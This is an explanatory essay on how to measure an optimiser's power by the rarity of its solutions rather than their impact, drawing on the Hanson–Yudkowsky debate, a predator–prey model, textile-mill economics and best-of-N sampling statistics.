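# Judging an optimiser's power by the problems it can solve rather than by the impact of its solutions

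## What an optimiser is and what its power could mean

An optimiser is a process that moves outcomes towards those that rank high in some ordering. A person looking for the cheapest flight is one, and so is the program that finds it. The word is useful in decision theory and in the theory of artificial intelligence because it covers processes with and without minds. It is harder to say what makes one optimiser more powerful than another. The American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Optimization* (2008) that the power lies in hitting very small targets in a very large space of possibilities, which comes down to how hard a problem the optimiser can solve. The impact of using a solution is a separate quantity, which can be tiny for a very hard problem or huge for a trivial one.

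### A chess player, natural selection and an engineer

Deep Blue was the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. No opponent could predict its exact moves, but an ordinary opponent could predict with great confidence that the game would end in one of the many positions that count as a win for Deep Blue. *Optimization* turns this into a working test: a process is worth treating as an optimiser when its result is easier to predict from its goals than from its inner workings. A billiard table fails the test because the only way to predict where the balls stop is to follow the collisions.

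Natural selection passes this test without foresight. Mutations arise by chance, but their survival does not depend on chance alone, because variants that leave more copies become more common. Over a few billion years, this process has produced organisms as complex as rabbits. The ordering here is reproductive success, but it sometimes breaks down. One gene variant can displace a second, the second a third, and the third the first. A process going round that loop has no consistent ranking to climb, so Yudkowsky does not count it as optimising while it does so.

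The design of a Toyota Corolla is an example of an engineer's optimisation. The car contains about 10<sup>29</sup> atoms, and almost no arrangement of those atoms is a vehicle. Even shuffling only the parts of the air conditioner would give thousands of different cars, nearly all without working air conditioning. The Corolla is far from the best car that the same atoms permit, but its designers still had to hit a minute target to get a car that runs. Crediting "the engineer" is shorthand. A reader objected that the same person, raised in the early 1900s, would have built something much worse. Yudkowsky agreed that a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science, which is one reason he preferred to speak of optimisation *processes*.

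The definition seems too loose, as the economist Robin Hanson pointed out in a comment on the same essay. If there is no limit on what preferences one may attribute, any behaviour optimises something. A stone, for example, could be said to optimise for staying where it is. Yudkowsky replied that attributing a preference is justified only if it helps predict behaviour in advance. His follow-up, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), gives the example of a coin that always lands heads. Someone could say the coin wants to land heads, but "it always lands heads" is shorter and predicts just as much.

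Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an "optimizing system" without reference to preferences, as a physical system that tends to move from a broad range of starting points into a small set of end states and keeps doing so when disturbed. Builders putting up a house qualify, because they rebuild a wall if someone knocks it down. The definition correctly excludes a bottle cap, because spilled water doesn't return to the bottle. The researcher Daniel Filan had noticed that some definitions would count the cap as an optimiser, since it keeps water molecules in a small region. Flint's definition does include a growing tree and even a ball rolling into a valley, and Flint argues that there is no answer to which part of the tree does the optimising. This is a drawback for judging ability, which has to belong to a solver that can be at least roughly separated from the problem,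 as a chess program or an engineer can.

### Outcomes, rankings and what would have happened anyway

Four things must be specified before anyone can say how well an optimiser did, and a railway junction can illustrate all four. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) uses one in studying what happens when a powerful agent pursues a slightly wrong goal. Two trains approach a junction with two switches, and each switch makes its train either go straight or turn.

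The *outcome space* is the set of all outcomes that count as possible. Here it has four members: both trains run straight, only train 1 turns, only train 2 turns, or both turn and collide. It grows quickly with the number of switches, and twenty would give just over a million settings. Somebody has to choose which outcomes to include, because a real junction can also have late trains, stopped trains and derailments, which this outcome space leaves out.

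A *preference ordering* only ranks the outcomes from best to worst. The people who run the junction rank both trains going straight first, a turn by train 2 second, a turn by train 1 third, and the collision last. The ordering doesn't show whether the collision is slightly or catastrophically worse than a needless turn. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes the same point with drinks. If all we know is that you choose tea over coffee and coffee over milk, then scores of 3, 2 and 1 describe you correctly, and so do 100, 0 and −8.

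A *utility function* assigns outcomes numbers that show how much better one is than another, as well as their order. Cross and colleagues give the four junction states values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. Gambles show what these amounts mean, a method Schwarz traces to Frank Ramsey and John von Neumann. Suppose the choice is between a sure turn by train 2, worth 0.7, and a gamble that ends either with both trains running straight, worth 0.9, or with a collision, worth 0. The two options are equally good when the chance of both trains running straight is 0.7 divided by 0.9, or seven in nine. Taken literally, these values describe a railway that would accept two chances in nine of a crash to spare one train a detour. No real railway has this utility function, even though many rank the outcomes in the same order.

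The zero point and the unit of a utility function are arbitrary, as they are on the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 Fahrenheit and 20 is 68, so "twice as hot" means nothing on either scale. Comparisons of gaps stay the same when the scale changes. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, and the two steps are also equal in Fahrenheit. Similarly, adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive number, does not change the preferences they represent.

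The *baseline distribution* is the set of probabilities the outcomes would have if the optimiser were absent or chose at random. If a coin toss set each switch, every junction state would have a probability of one in four. But if springs returned the switches to straight whenever nobody touched them, the best outcome would be nearly certain without an operator, and an operator who achieved it would have achieved very little. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later attempt to formalise the subject mathematically, allows the baseline to be either what one expects if nobody acts or the result of some default action. One commenter there doubted that this settles much. A taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and the commenter argued that finding the right default probabilities may be most of the difficulty in explaining why. The doubt seems fair, because outside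 games and toy junctions the baseline is usually the least well defined of the four ingredients.

Cross and colleagues put the pieces together in a definition of an optimiser that takes three inputs: a starting distribution, a target value function and a number *k* for "optimizing power". At *k* = 0 the distribution stays as it was. As *k* rises, the expected value of the target never falls, and as *k* grows without limit, nearly all the probability gathers where the target is close to its maximum. One example is their Boltzmann optimiser. It multiplies each state's starting probability by e raised to the power of *k* times the state's value, then rescales so that everything sums to one. With the junction's values and a coin-toss start, the formula gives these probabilities:

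| State of the junction | Value | *k* = 0 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains run straight | 0.9 | 25% | 35.3% | 87.6% |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 25% | 28.9% | 11.8% |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 25% | 21.4% | 0.6% |
| Both turn and collide | 0.0 | 25% | 14.4% | 0.01% |

*k* is not a general measure of power, because it is a parameter of one particular optimiser and other optimisers have different parameters. The same definition admits a process that puts all the probability on the best state as soon as *k* exceeds zero. That process does better at *k* = 0.001 than the optimiser in the table does at *k* = 10.

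### Three quantities under one name

In ordinary talk about optimisers, "power" can refer to the outcome reached, to the search effort, or to the impact.

An optimiser's power could mean how high the outcome it reaches ranks in the preference ordering, among all the outcomes that were possible. Yudkowsky's measure uses this sense of power and scores, in bits, how improbable a result that good would be under the baseline.

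Search effort is the trials, time and computation that a particular method uses. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* distinguished it from power, which an outside observer can see without knowing how a mind searches, whereas effort depends entirely on the searcher. Another reader, Tim Tyler, had pointed out in 2008 that if only the quality of the result counts, and not time or resources, the best algorithm is usually the one that tries every possibility.

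Impact is how much the world changes because somebody found the solution and used it. It depends on the solution and also on how many people use it, what they use it for, and what they would have done without it.

"Power" also has other meanings. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses it for the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, the kind of power that money confers before anyone spends it. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) apply the phrase "optimization power" to a definition of intelligence by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This is close to *problem-solving ability*, which here means the quality of the solutions an optimiser can find across a stated range of problems with stated resources. The outcome on a single occasion is only weak evidence about this ability.

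An invented example distinguishes the three quantities. Engineer A works on a laboratory instrument used by ten people worldwide. It needs a seal that holds at a temperature where every material anyone has tried cracks or leaks, and specialists have failed to find one for years. After six months and 400 prototypes, A finds a seal that works, which saves each user an hour a day. Engineer B works on a ticket machine that ten million people use daily. Its "confirm" button is so close to the edge of the screen that people miss it and have to press again. B moves the button in ten minutes, as any colleague would have done, which saves each user two seconds a day.

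B's fix saves about 5,600 hours a day and A's saves ten, so B's impact is more than 500 times A's. A ranks higher on the outcome reached, because hardly any possible seal does as well as A's, while most sensible places for the button do as well as B's. The two outcome spaces have nothing in common, so comparing them takes some care, but no plausible way of counting would put B ahead. A also ranks higher on search effort, though this need not have been so. If A had had a better theory of the material and the third prototype had worked, the seal would be exactly as good and users would gain the same hour, but the number of trials would have been more than 99 per cent lower. If instead A's work stayed the same and a million laboratories bought the instrument, A's impact would be far larger than B's, even though A would not have solved anything further.

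Which quantity to judge depends on what the judgement is for. An inspector deciding which of the two machines to check first should care about impact, and so should a historian of public transport. But if a third machine fails in a way nobody has seen before, whoever chooses between A and B to repair it needs to predict how well each would handle a new problem, and the hours saved by people buying tickets don't predict that. The seal is a reason to send A, though the button is hardly a reason against B, who may be just as able but not yet have had a problem hard enough to show it.

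The question took shape in 2008, when Hanson responded to Yudkowsky's essay *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* with a history of growth measured by population and resource use. Yudkowsky replied that he was interested in the optimisation behind such totals. They argued in June and again in November, and Yudkowsky published the posts defining his measure between the two exchanges.

Someone judging an optimiser's ability would naturally start by setting aside impact, which mixes the solution with everything that happened to it afterwards. The next step is to score the solution by how rare equally good ones are, and to decide whether the score should also count *how much* better the solution is than the alternatives. Equally rare solutions can be unequally hard to find, so the score needs a correction for easy search. It also needs one for hindsight, because an answer tends to look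 obvious once one has seen it. The corrected score still reflects the optimiser's money, computing power and luck, which have to be separated from its ability. Comparing optimisers that work on different problems comes last, because any errors left from the earlier steps will affect the comparison.

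## Why effects on the world are a poor gauge of problem-solving ability

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about why growth on Earth had sometimes sped up sharply and what those speed-ups implied for machines that could improve themselves. Hanson treated the growth record as evidence about optimisers, but Yudkowsky thought it showed very little about them.

### Hanson's test against the growth record

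Yudkowsky divided the history of life into a meta level, the process that does the optimising (mutation, reproduction and selection), and an object level, the things it produces, such as cats and butterflies. Most innovations change only the object level. Sex was an exception, because combining two parents' genes changed how selection worked. He gave writing and science a similar role in human history, and wrote that after such changes "everything proceeds faster from there".

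In *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* (2008), Hanson derived predictions from the view that changes to the optimising process matter most. The largest jumps in growth should coincide with the arrival of natural selection and of human culture. Cells, sex, writing and science should bring smaller jumps, and other innovations even smaller ones. Hanson's own history used population and resource totals, which he called "realized capability" and which measure impact.

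Hanson found little support for the predictions. One list of dramatic events in the fossil record has five entries, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first multicellular animals 0.6 billion years ago. Perhaps two of the five were in the same class as cells and sex, and none was a change of the supposedly largest sort. Human culture hardly stood out compared with these events. For more recent times, where the data are better, Hanson compared the arrival of humans, farming and industry. All three changed growth rates by similar amounts, whereas on Yudkowsky's account the first change should be far larger than the other two. He also thought it implausible that writing had caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much.

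Hanson granted that the fossil record is too poor for a strong test, but two of his readers thought he had misread it. One pointed out that North America's large mammals disappeared at roughly the time humans arrived, and the other that nobody finds pottery from before human culture. Whether culture counts as a dramatic event therefore depends on what one looks for in the record.

### The steps between a solution and its effects

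Yudkowsky resumed the argument in November with *The First World Takeover*, which described the first molecule that made copies of itself. The Earth's crust and magma far outweigh everything alive, yet he expected life to shape the fate of the universe, which would then depend on that one molecule. Natural selection at that stage was about as crude as an optimiser can be, with no sex and no DNA to store information accurately, but it had an enormous effect because nothing else was optimising.

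On 21 November, Yudkowsky replied to Hanson's predictions in *Observing Optimization*, writing that it had not occurred to him to derive anything of the kind. He was trying to measure "the optimization velocity of information, not production or growth rates". For natural selection, this meant the time a new adaptation takes to replace an old one after conditions change. He thought that knowledge eventually turns into power, but only after a long chain of causes, and that counting wolves, people or grain gives little idea of what happened at the start of that chain.

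He argued by example. Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is roughly this:

1. A better solution changes the world only through further steps, such as who adopts it, how rivals respond and which resources are limited.
2. These steps can shrink, cancel or reverse the effect while the solution stays exactly as good.
3. The historical record mostly shows the end of the chain, with too little about the steps in between for anyone to work backwards.
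4. Therefore population and growth rates do not measure how good the optimiser was.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold. The most surprising premise, that an effect can be reversed, is also the easiest to check.

### A better wolf can mean fewer wolves

Yudkowsky imagined a new kind of wolf that uses 10% more energy a day and hunts 20% better. He wrote, without giving a calculation, that if prey is limited, the new wolf will replace the old one and the sustainable number of wolves will fall. In a standard predator–prey model, the new wolf does replace the old one, but the number of wolves can rise or fall. The version below uses invented figures for illustration.

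Let N be the number of deer and W the number of wolves:

```
dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − aNW
dW/dt = eaNW − mW
```

Here *r* is the yearly growth rate of the deer when they are scarce, and *K* is the number of deer the land could feed if there were no wolves. One wolf catches a share *a* of the deer each year, and each deer eaten adds *e* wolves. The wolves' yearly death rate is *m*. It stands in for their energy needs, because a wolf with a higher *m* has to eat more to replace itself. The populations stop changing when both right-hand sides are zero, which happens at these numbers:

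```
N* = m/(ea)
W* = (r/a)(1 − N*/K)
```

In a valley that could feed 1,000 deer, with *r* = 0.5, *a* = 0.01, *e* = 0.05 and *m* = 0.25, the deer settle at 500 and the wolves at 25, and each wolf eats five deer a year. Then a few of the new wolves arrive, with *a* = 0.012 and *m* = 0.275. At 500 deer, each of them produces 0.3 young a year against a death rate of 0.275, so their numbers grow. As they spread, the deer fall towards 458. At that level the old wolves produce only 0.23 young a year against a death rate of 0.25, and they die out.

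*Analysis of a functional response with prey-density dependent handling time* (2021) proves the same rule for predators that need time to handle each catch. In a constant environment, a new predator can invade if and only if the prey would settle at a lower number with it than with the resident predator. Evolution therefore pushes the number of prey down as far as it can.

After the takeover the valley has between 22 and 23 wolves instead of 25, a fall of about 10%. Yudkowsky's prediction holds here. But suppose a neighbouring valley has poorer grazing and could feed only 625 deer, with everything else the same. It would have about 11 wolves after the takeover instead of 10, a rise of about 11%.

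The reason is that the number of wolves equals the yearly surplus of deer divided by what each wolf eats. A new wolf eats 5.5 deer a year instead of five, so the wolves become fewer unless the surplus grows by more than 10%. The surplus is greatest when the deer are at half of *K*. In the good valley they were already there, and hunting them harder reduced the surplus slightly. In the poor valley they were at 80% of *K*, crowded and short of food, and thinning them out raised the surplus by 22%. The change in wolf numbers depends only on where the deer stood beforehand:

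| Deer before, as a share of *K* | Deer after | Change in the number of wolves |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 23% | −14% |
| 50% | 46% | −10% |
| 71% | 65% | none |
| 80% | 73% | +11% |
| 90% | 83% | +46% |

*Stochastic dynamics of predator-prey interactions* sets out the classical Lotka–Volterra equations, in which prey have no upper limit and the number of predators settles at the prey's growth rate divided by the attack rate, so making predators 20% better at hunting always reduces their number by about 17%. *Multi‐scale effects of habitat loss and the role of trait evolution* describes very efficient consumers that have pushed their food supply below its most productive level, so that eating less can raise their numbers. Rohr and Loeuille (2022) report, from several theoretical studies, that evolution only rarely optimises the properties of whole populations or ecosystems.

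An effect can therefore change sign while the solution stays equally good, and this example supports that premise more firmly than Yudkowsky's own version did. Some effects are still useful, though. The number of deer falls by 8% in both valleys, because the level at which they settle doesn't depend on *K* or *r*, so somebody who knew the model could rank the two kinds of wolf by counting deer. Without the model, an observer would more naturally count wolves, and would conclude that the same change was an improvement in one valley and a setback in the other.

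### Looms, newspapers and weapons

Yudkowsky gave a business example that he half-remembered from a talk by Warren Buffett or Charles Munger, who ran Berkshire Hathaway. It was probably Munger's 1994 talk, which the blog post *Elementary worldly wisdom* quotes at length. When Berkshire owned textile mills, people told Buffett about a new loom that would do twice as much work as the old ones. Buffett hoped it wouldn't work, because if it did he would close the mill. He expected the buyers of the cloth to get the whole benefit.

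Munger, in *Poor Charlie's Almanack*, contrasts the textile mill with the only newspaper in Oshkosh. If somebody invented a cheaper way to typeset the pages, the newspaper's owner would keep all the savings. The inventors of the loom and the typesetting machine could be equally able, yet the newspaper's owner would gain a great deal and the mill's owner nothing. Munger adds that he had never seen a sales projection that worked out how much of the saving the buyer would keep.

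Berkshire Hathaway's *Chairman's Letter* for 1985, the year the company decided to close its mills, reports that new textile machinery usually promised better returns on paper than the same money would earn in the company's very profitable sweet and newspaper businesses. But competitors bought similar machinery, and prices fell across the industry. Burlington Industries, the largest American textile company, made about $3 billion of capital investments between 1964 and 1985. By the end, each share had about a third of its original purchasing power. Competitors' machinery only partly explains this decline, because foreign mills that paid a small fraction of the American minimum wage did much of the damage, but cheap foreign labour can also keep a good machine from earning much.

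Buffett considered the managers of his mills as good as those of his more profitable businesses. He concluded that a manager's financial record depends far more on the business than on skill, though he thought skill helps considerably.

The textile case is weaker evidence against Hanson than Yudkowsky supposed. The mill owners' profit disappeared, but cloth stayed cheaper, and customers could buy more of it or spend the savings on something else. Hanson's figures covered whole economies, so they might well include a gain that had passed from owners to customers. The case does show that the *adopter's* profit is a bad guide to the quality of an invention.

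Weapons are a harder case for Hanson. A deadlier weapon may take as much ingenuity as a better plough. Yudkowsky thought it would probably not change the population the land can sustain, because fewer people means more food for each, and the population grows back. If it had any effect, he thought, it would reduce that population. If one group uses the weapon to take another's land, the world's total population can end up where it began, and the invention would not appear in a history based on such totals.

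### Farming, where the effect was huge

Farming is the opposite case. When Hanson raised it in June, Yudkowsky replied that it hadn't crossed his mind as a major innovation. He said that people noticed sown seeds grow into plants and told their friends and children, and that this had no "direct significance to optimization". But in some areas, he said, farming led to a hundred times as many people, though they were worse fed than before. As farming skills improved, farmers produced surpluses, which tax collectors took to pay for governments, cities and specialised professions. People in the cities then invented writing, so he agreed with Hanson that writing came after farming.

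If Yudkowsky is right about the seeds, one of the largest effects in history came from a rather easy discovery. Hanson instead saw farming as the result of many small innovations in managing plants and animals, which built up until people knew enough to live in one place. That would make farming a considerable feat of problem-solving spread over many generations. We can't use the size of the effect to choose between these accounts, because both are meant to explain the same growth in population.

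Farming also complicates the premise that solutions come first and effects come last. A hundred times as many people meant a hundred times as many brains looking for further solutions, so the effect of one discovery became a cause of later ones. Yudkowsky made this point himself, and said that farming may therefore have changed the optimising process after all. The premise needs a small amendment, because impact can increase a society's capacity to solve problems even if no individual gets any better at it.

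Pope similarly argues, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, that humanity rose because each generation could build on the progress of the one before, not because individual brains suddenly became much better at learning. Yudkowsky, by contrast, considered a case where the effect is small. He judged that cat brains have little lasting effect on the world because what a cat learns is lost when it dies. This would be true however clever the cat was, so the small effect doesn't show how well cats solve problems.

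### Williams and the measurement of progress

How advanced an optimiser's products seem may be an unreliable measure of its power, as numbers and profits are. Before the 1960s, biologists widely assumed that evolution made progress over time and that modern humans stood at the top. In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), Williams spent most of a chapter questioning the usual measures of this progress.

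One of these measures was complexity of form, and a biologist who uses it has to decide which stage of life to measure. An amphibian's genome has to hold the instructions for both a tadpole and an adult, so by one way of counting a frog is more advanced than a mammal. The liver fluke, a parasitic worm that biologists thought of as simple, passes through even more forms. It swims through water using tiny hairs, burrows into a snail, multiplies there in two different forms, wriggles out with a tail, settles on a blade of grass, and becomes an adult inside a sheep that eats it. It would be odd to rank the fluke above the sheep because of this life cycle.

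Williams also questioned whether modern forms showed progress over older ones. He observed that fishery biologists greatly feared archaic fishes such as the lamprey and the bowfin because they were "such outstandingly effective competitors". Apparent progress may only be one set of adaptations replacing another as conditions change. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, reviewing the book in *Science*, praised it for explaining evolution without the idea of progress.

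This supports the premise that one can't work backwards from the record. Better fossils wouldn't help, because a biologist with a perfect specimen of every fluke and every frog would still have no agreed scale on which to rank them. Hindsight makes the problem worse, and Yudkowsky recalled a dispute over whether the Cambrian explosion looks so creative only because we know what descended from it. Williams's criticism doesn't rule out narrower comparisons, such as whether one of two wolves in the same valley is better at living on scarce deer, because these don't depend on any view of progress.

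### Hanson's demand for evidence

Hanson had asked in June why anyone should expect a change in the optimising process to cause a future speed-up if past speed-ups had no connection with such changes. In November he further objected that if Yudkowsky couldn't connect his abstractions to the historical record, he needed to connect them to some other data. Without that, Hanson couldn't see how anyone could have much confidence in them. Hanson took his own abstractions from the study of economic growth, where thousands of researchers had tried them out over decades.

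A serious objection is that anyone who holds that effects do not measure optimisation can keep a theory of optimisation whatever the effects turn out to be. Yudkowsky came close to doing this later the same day, in *Life's Story Continues*, when he went through Hanson's list of events. He wrote that most of the record would reflect ordinary innovations making others possible, because changes to the optimising process are rare. He thought it was a matter of taste whether the cell counted as such a change, and when he reached DNA he cheerfully remarked that his abstractions were already breaking down. The data can hardly refute a theory if its categories are not settled until the data are known.

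A reader's later defence, in *[SEQ RERUN] Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, has the same weakness. The reader argued that the deeper a change lies in the optimising process, the longer its effects take to appear, so nobody should expect an immediate kink in the growth curve. That may be true, but the reader gave no estimate of the delay, so a speed-up at almost any later date would fit the argument.

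Yudkowsky replied that how much evidence a theory needs depends on how heavily one relies on it. Forecasting how fast an economy will double requires a close fit to the data. Answering whether rabbit fossils should turn up in Precambrian rock requires much less, and he tried to make predictions about AI only when they looked about that easy. He also held that a series of growth rates describes what happened but not why, so it doesn't show whether an innovation sped up the process that produced later innovations.

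Yudkowsky also conceded that he might have to discard his own theory if Hanson had a simpler causal model, with fewer parameters, that fitted the data well and made ideas like "optimization efficiency" unnecessary. He guessed, without doing the mathematics, that evolution would speed up with the logarithm of population size until the population had tried all the nearby mutations. He thought that biologists could test this in a laboratory, which might supply some of the missing data. Years later, in *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he still kept gains in intelligence apart from economic and technological growth, and still described the formal treatment of those gains as barely begun.

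The claim about measurement doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's theory of history, which in 2008 had many adjustable parts and little data behind it, and about which Hanson had the stronger arguments. The wolf result requires only textbook ecology, and the mill result requires only the ordinary economics of competition, which is Hanson's own field. The claim also means that Yudkowsky can't use the vast consequences of the first replicator as evidence that early natural selection was good at solving problems, and he didn't think it was.

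Impact depends on ability, uptake, competition and stakes, and it can be good evidence of ability when the other three are the same for everyone compared. If two engineers each design a loom for the same mill and one design cuts costs by twice as much, the difference probably reflects the designs. It is much harder to infer anything about ability when one inventor's machine made its owner rich and another's did not, or when one people's discovery fed a continent and another's stayed in a single valley. In those cases, one has to examine the solution itself and ask how many of the available alternatives would have done as well.

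## Scoring a solution by how rare equally good ones are

Yudkowsky's measure turns the question of how many alternatives would have done as well into a number of bits. A judge who wants to use it takes these steps:

1. Fix the preference ordering, from the worst outcome to the best.
2. Fix the outcome space.
3. Give every outcome its probability under the baseline distribution.
4. Add up the probabilities of the outcome the optimiser reached and of all the others that rank equal to it or higher.
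5. Take minus the base-two logarithm of that total.

If *x* is the outcome reached and *y* is an outcome drawn at random from the baseline, the optimisation power of *x* is

```
OP(x) = −log2 P(y ranks at least as high as x)
```

In a finite space, *Measuring Optimization Power* divides the number of outcomes at least as good as the solution by the number of all outcomes, which is the same as giving every outcome an equal probability. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives a version with unequal probabilities, which also works when there are infinitely many outcomes.

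The fourth step includes every outcome at least as good as the one achieved, because the rarity of one exact outcome doesn't distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. Every order of a shuffled pack of cards is equally rare, with a probability of about one in 8 × 10<sup>67</sup>. A shuffle is unusual only if few other orders would place at least as high on some ranking.

### From probabilities to bits

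The simplest case has eight equally likely outcomes and no ties.

| Outcome reached | Share at least as good | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1/8 | 3 |
| Second best | 2/8 | 2 |
| Third best | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| Fourth best | 4/8 | 1 |
| Fifth best | 5/8 | 0.68 |
| Sixth best | 6/8 | 0.42 |
| Seventh best | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| Worst | 8/8 | 0 |

Each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that do as well. Yudkowsky wanted logarithms because the raw fractions soon become unmanageably small. For example, someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

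The score doesn't depend on the stakes. Yudkowsky imagines a single switch that decides whether the world survives, and nobody knows which position it is in. Forcing it into the right position scores one bit, the same as forcing a switch that turns on a porch light.

A one-in-a-million result scores log2(1,000,000), or 19.9 bits. The mathematician Stuart Armstrong quoted this example in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), along with the explanation that such a solution would take a million random tries to match, and asked what exactly that meant. It has to mean that a million tries is the average wait for a success when each try has a one-in-a-million chance. But half of all searches succeed within about 693,000 tries, and 37% have not succeeded after a million.

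Medical statisticians apply the same formula to a trial's *p*-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the hypothesis under test is true. They call the output an S-value, or surprisal. Four heads in a row from a fair coin have a probability of one in 16, so they carry four bits of surprise (Huber, 2025, *Interpreting statistical evidence with S values*). *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science* suggests reading any such score as a run of heads, where one head is no surprise and ten would make most people doubt the coin. A one-in-a-million solution is about as surprising as 20 heads in a row.

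A reader of Yudkowsky's post noticed that this measure shares a problem with *p*-values. Suppose any optimiser that might have been at work would have scored at least 100 bits, and the result scores ten. Chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries, yet the result is evidence that there was no optimiser, because an optimiser would have done far better. So a high score is not enough to show that something was optimising, because that also depends on how probable this particular result would be if something were. The objection matters less to a judge who already knows that an engineer or a program produced the solution and only wants to know how good it is.

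### Adding scores together

Bits add up across independent problems. If an optimiser hits a target with baseline probability 1/4 in one problem and 1/8 in another, the probability of hitting both by chance is 1/32. The optimiser scores two bits on the first problem, three on the second, and five on the two together.

The bits add only if the two targets are independent. If hitting the 1/8 target always meant hitting the 1/4 target too, a random choice would hit both one time in eight, and the pair would score three bits instead of five.

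The joint score for several problems also depends on how their combined outcomes are ranked. For example, an optimiser might get the second-best outcome in each of two independent problems, which both have eight equally likely outcomes worth 1 to 8 points. Each result earns two bits. If a rival must do at least as well in both problems to count as its equal, four of the 64 combinations qualify and the joint score is four bits. If only the total number of points matters, the best outcome in one problem can make up for the third-best in the other, so six combinations qualify and the joint score is about 3.4 bits. Adding the separate scores gives the correct joint score when the judge ranks the problems separately, or when the optimiser has reached the best outcome in each.

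Adding up scores can also count the same work many times. Suppose a chess program wins 100 games and each win is worth 20 bits. The program scores 2,000 bits, because it had to find its moves afresh in every game. Yudkowsky observed that Deep Blue's programmers only had to write the program once, and that people tend to be no more impressed by all of a program's solutions than by the writing of the program. It is valid to score either the program or its programmers, but the totals differ, so a judge has to say which optimiser is being scored.

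### What random draws would score

A score in bits is easier to interpret when compared with the scores of random draws. Suppose the outcomes form a continuous range without ties, and we draw one at random from the baseline. Let *U* be the baseline probability of doing at least as well as that draw. *U* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, because a tenth of all draws land in the best tenth, and likewise for any other fraction. The score is −log2 *U*, so the chance that it exceeds *s* bits is 2<sup>−s</sup>. Half of all random draws score more than one bit, and one in 1,024 scores more than ten. The score therefore has an exponential distribution, with an average of 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits.

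Now let the sampler make *N* independent draws and keep the best. Measured in natural logarithms, each draw's score behaves like the lifetime of a light bulb that lasts an hour on average and doesn't age, so that an old bulb is as good as a new one. The best score corresponds to the last bulb to fail. With *N* bulbs burning, the first failure comes after 1/*N* hours on average. The survivors are as good as new, so the next failure takes another 1/(*N* − 1) hours, and so on until one bulb is left, which takes an hour by itself. The total is H<sub>N</sub> = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/*N*. Dividing by ln 2, which is 0.693, converts it to bits:

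```
average score of the best of N draws = H_N / ln 2 ≈ log2 N + 0.83
```

The approximation holds because H<sub>N</sub> is close to ln *N* + 0.577 when *N* is large.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, makes the same reduction to the largest of *N* exponential variables. The paper studies a common way of improving a language model's answers, which is to generate several and keep the one that a scoring program rates highest. Mroueh uses a slightly different quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the original. It equals ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N* in natural units when there are no ties, and is at most that under weaker assumptions. The last column of the table converts it to bits.

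| Draws (*N*) | log2 *N* | Average score of the best draw | Divergence from the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.44 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 4.23 | 2.02 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 7.48 | 5.22 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 10.80 | 8.52 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.93 | 20.76 | 18.49 |

Once *N* is large, doubling the number of draws adds about one bit to the average score of the best draw. The best of about 560,000 draws averages 19.9 bits, the score of a one-in-a-million solution.

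In the first row, Yudkowsky's measure gives an average of 1.44 bits to someone who doesn't optimise, so a score of one or two bits isn't evidence of skill. Even with only eight equally likely outcomes, a random choice averages 1.09 bits. The divergence avoids this by giving a single random draw a score of zero. But it compares two whole distributions, so a judge can't score one solution without knowing how often the optimiser reaches each outcome. For a single solution, it seems simplest to keep Yudkowsky's formula and remember that random choices also score above zero on average.

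### How the outcome space changes the score

Tim Tyler complained that the measure mostly reflects the size of the space. His example was finding the smallest prime number above a million. If the answer has to be below a billion, there are about a billion candidates and the right one scores 29.9 bits. Raising the limit to a trillion increases the score to 39.9 bits, although finding the answer takes no more work.

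Armstrong made the point with an even easier task. A machine has to print a whole number, and lower numbers are better, so it prints 0. A printer limited to ten digits can produce 10<sup>10</sup> different numbers, and the score is 33.2 bits. With a twenty-digit printer, the machine still prints 0, but the score rises to 66.4 bits because it could have printed far more numbers that are worse.

Counting doesn't work when the number of possible answers is unlimited. Suppose any whole number from 1 upwards is allowed and *higher* numbers are better. Only 999,999 numbers are worse than one million, and infinitely many are better. If we count up to a limit and keep raising it, the share of answers at least as good as one million approaches one, so its score approaches zero. The same is true of any other number. A baseline with unequal probabilities gives a definite score, but not necessarily a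 sensible one. If the probability is one half for 1, a quarter for 2, an eighth for 3 and so on, one million scores 999,999 bits.

A judge can also inflate a score by adding outcomes that could never happen. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposed a list with one outcome in which the laws of physics hold and a huge number in which they break in different ways. Anyone who prefers physics to hold would then appear to be an extremely powerful optimiser. Weighting the outcomes by their baseline probability prevents this, because the impossible ones add nothing to the total.

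The same weighting keeps the score from changing when one outcome is arbitrarily split into several. At the railway junction, a coin toss makes four outcomes equally likely, so getting both trains straight through earns two bits. Suppose an insurance assessor divides the collision outcome into 13 kinds. The list now has 16 outcomes, and counting them would give the same signalman four bits. But the 13 kinds of collision still have a combined probability of one quarter, so weighting by probability keeps the score at two bits.

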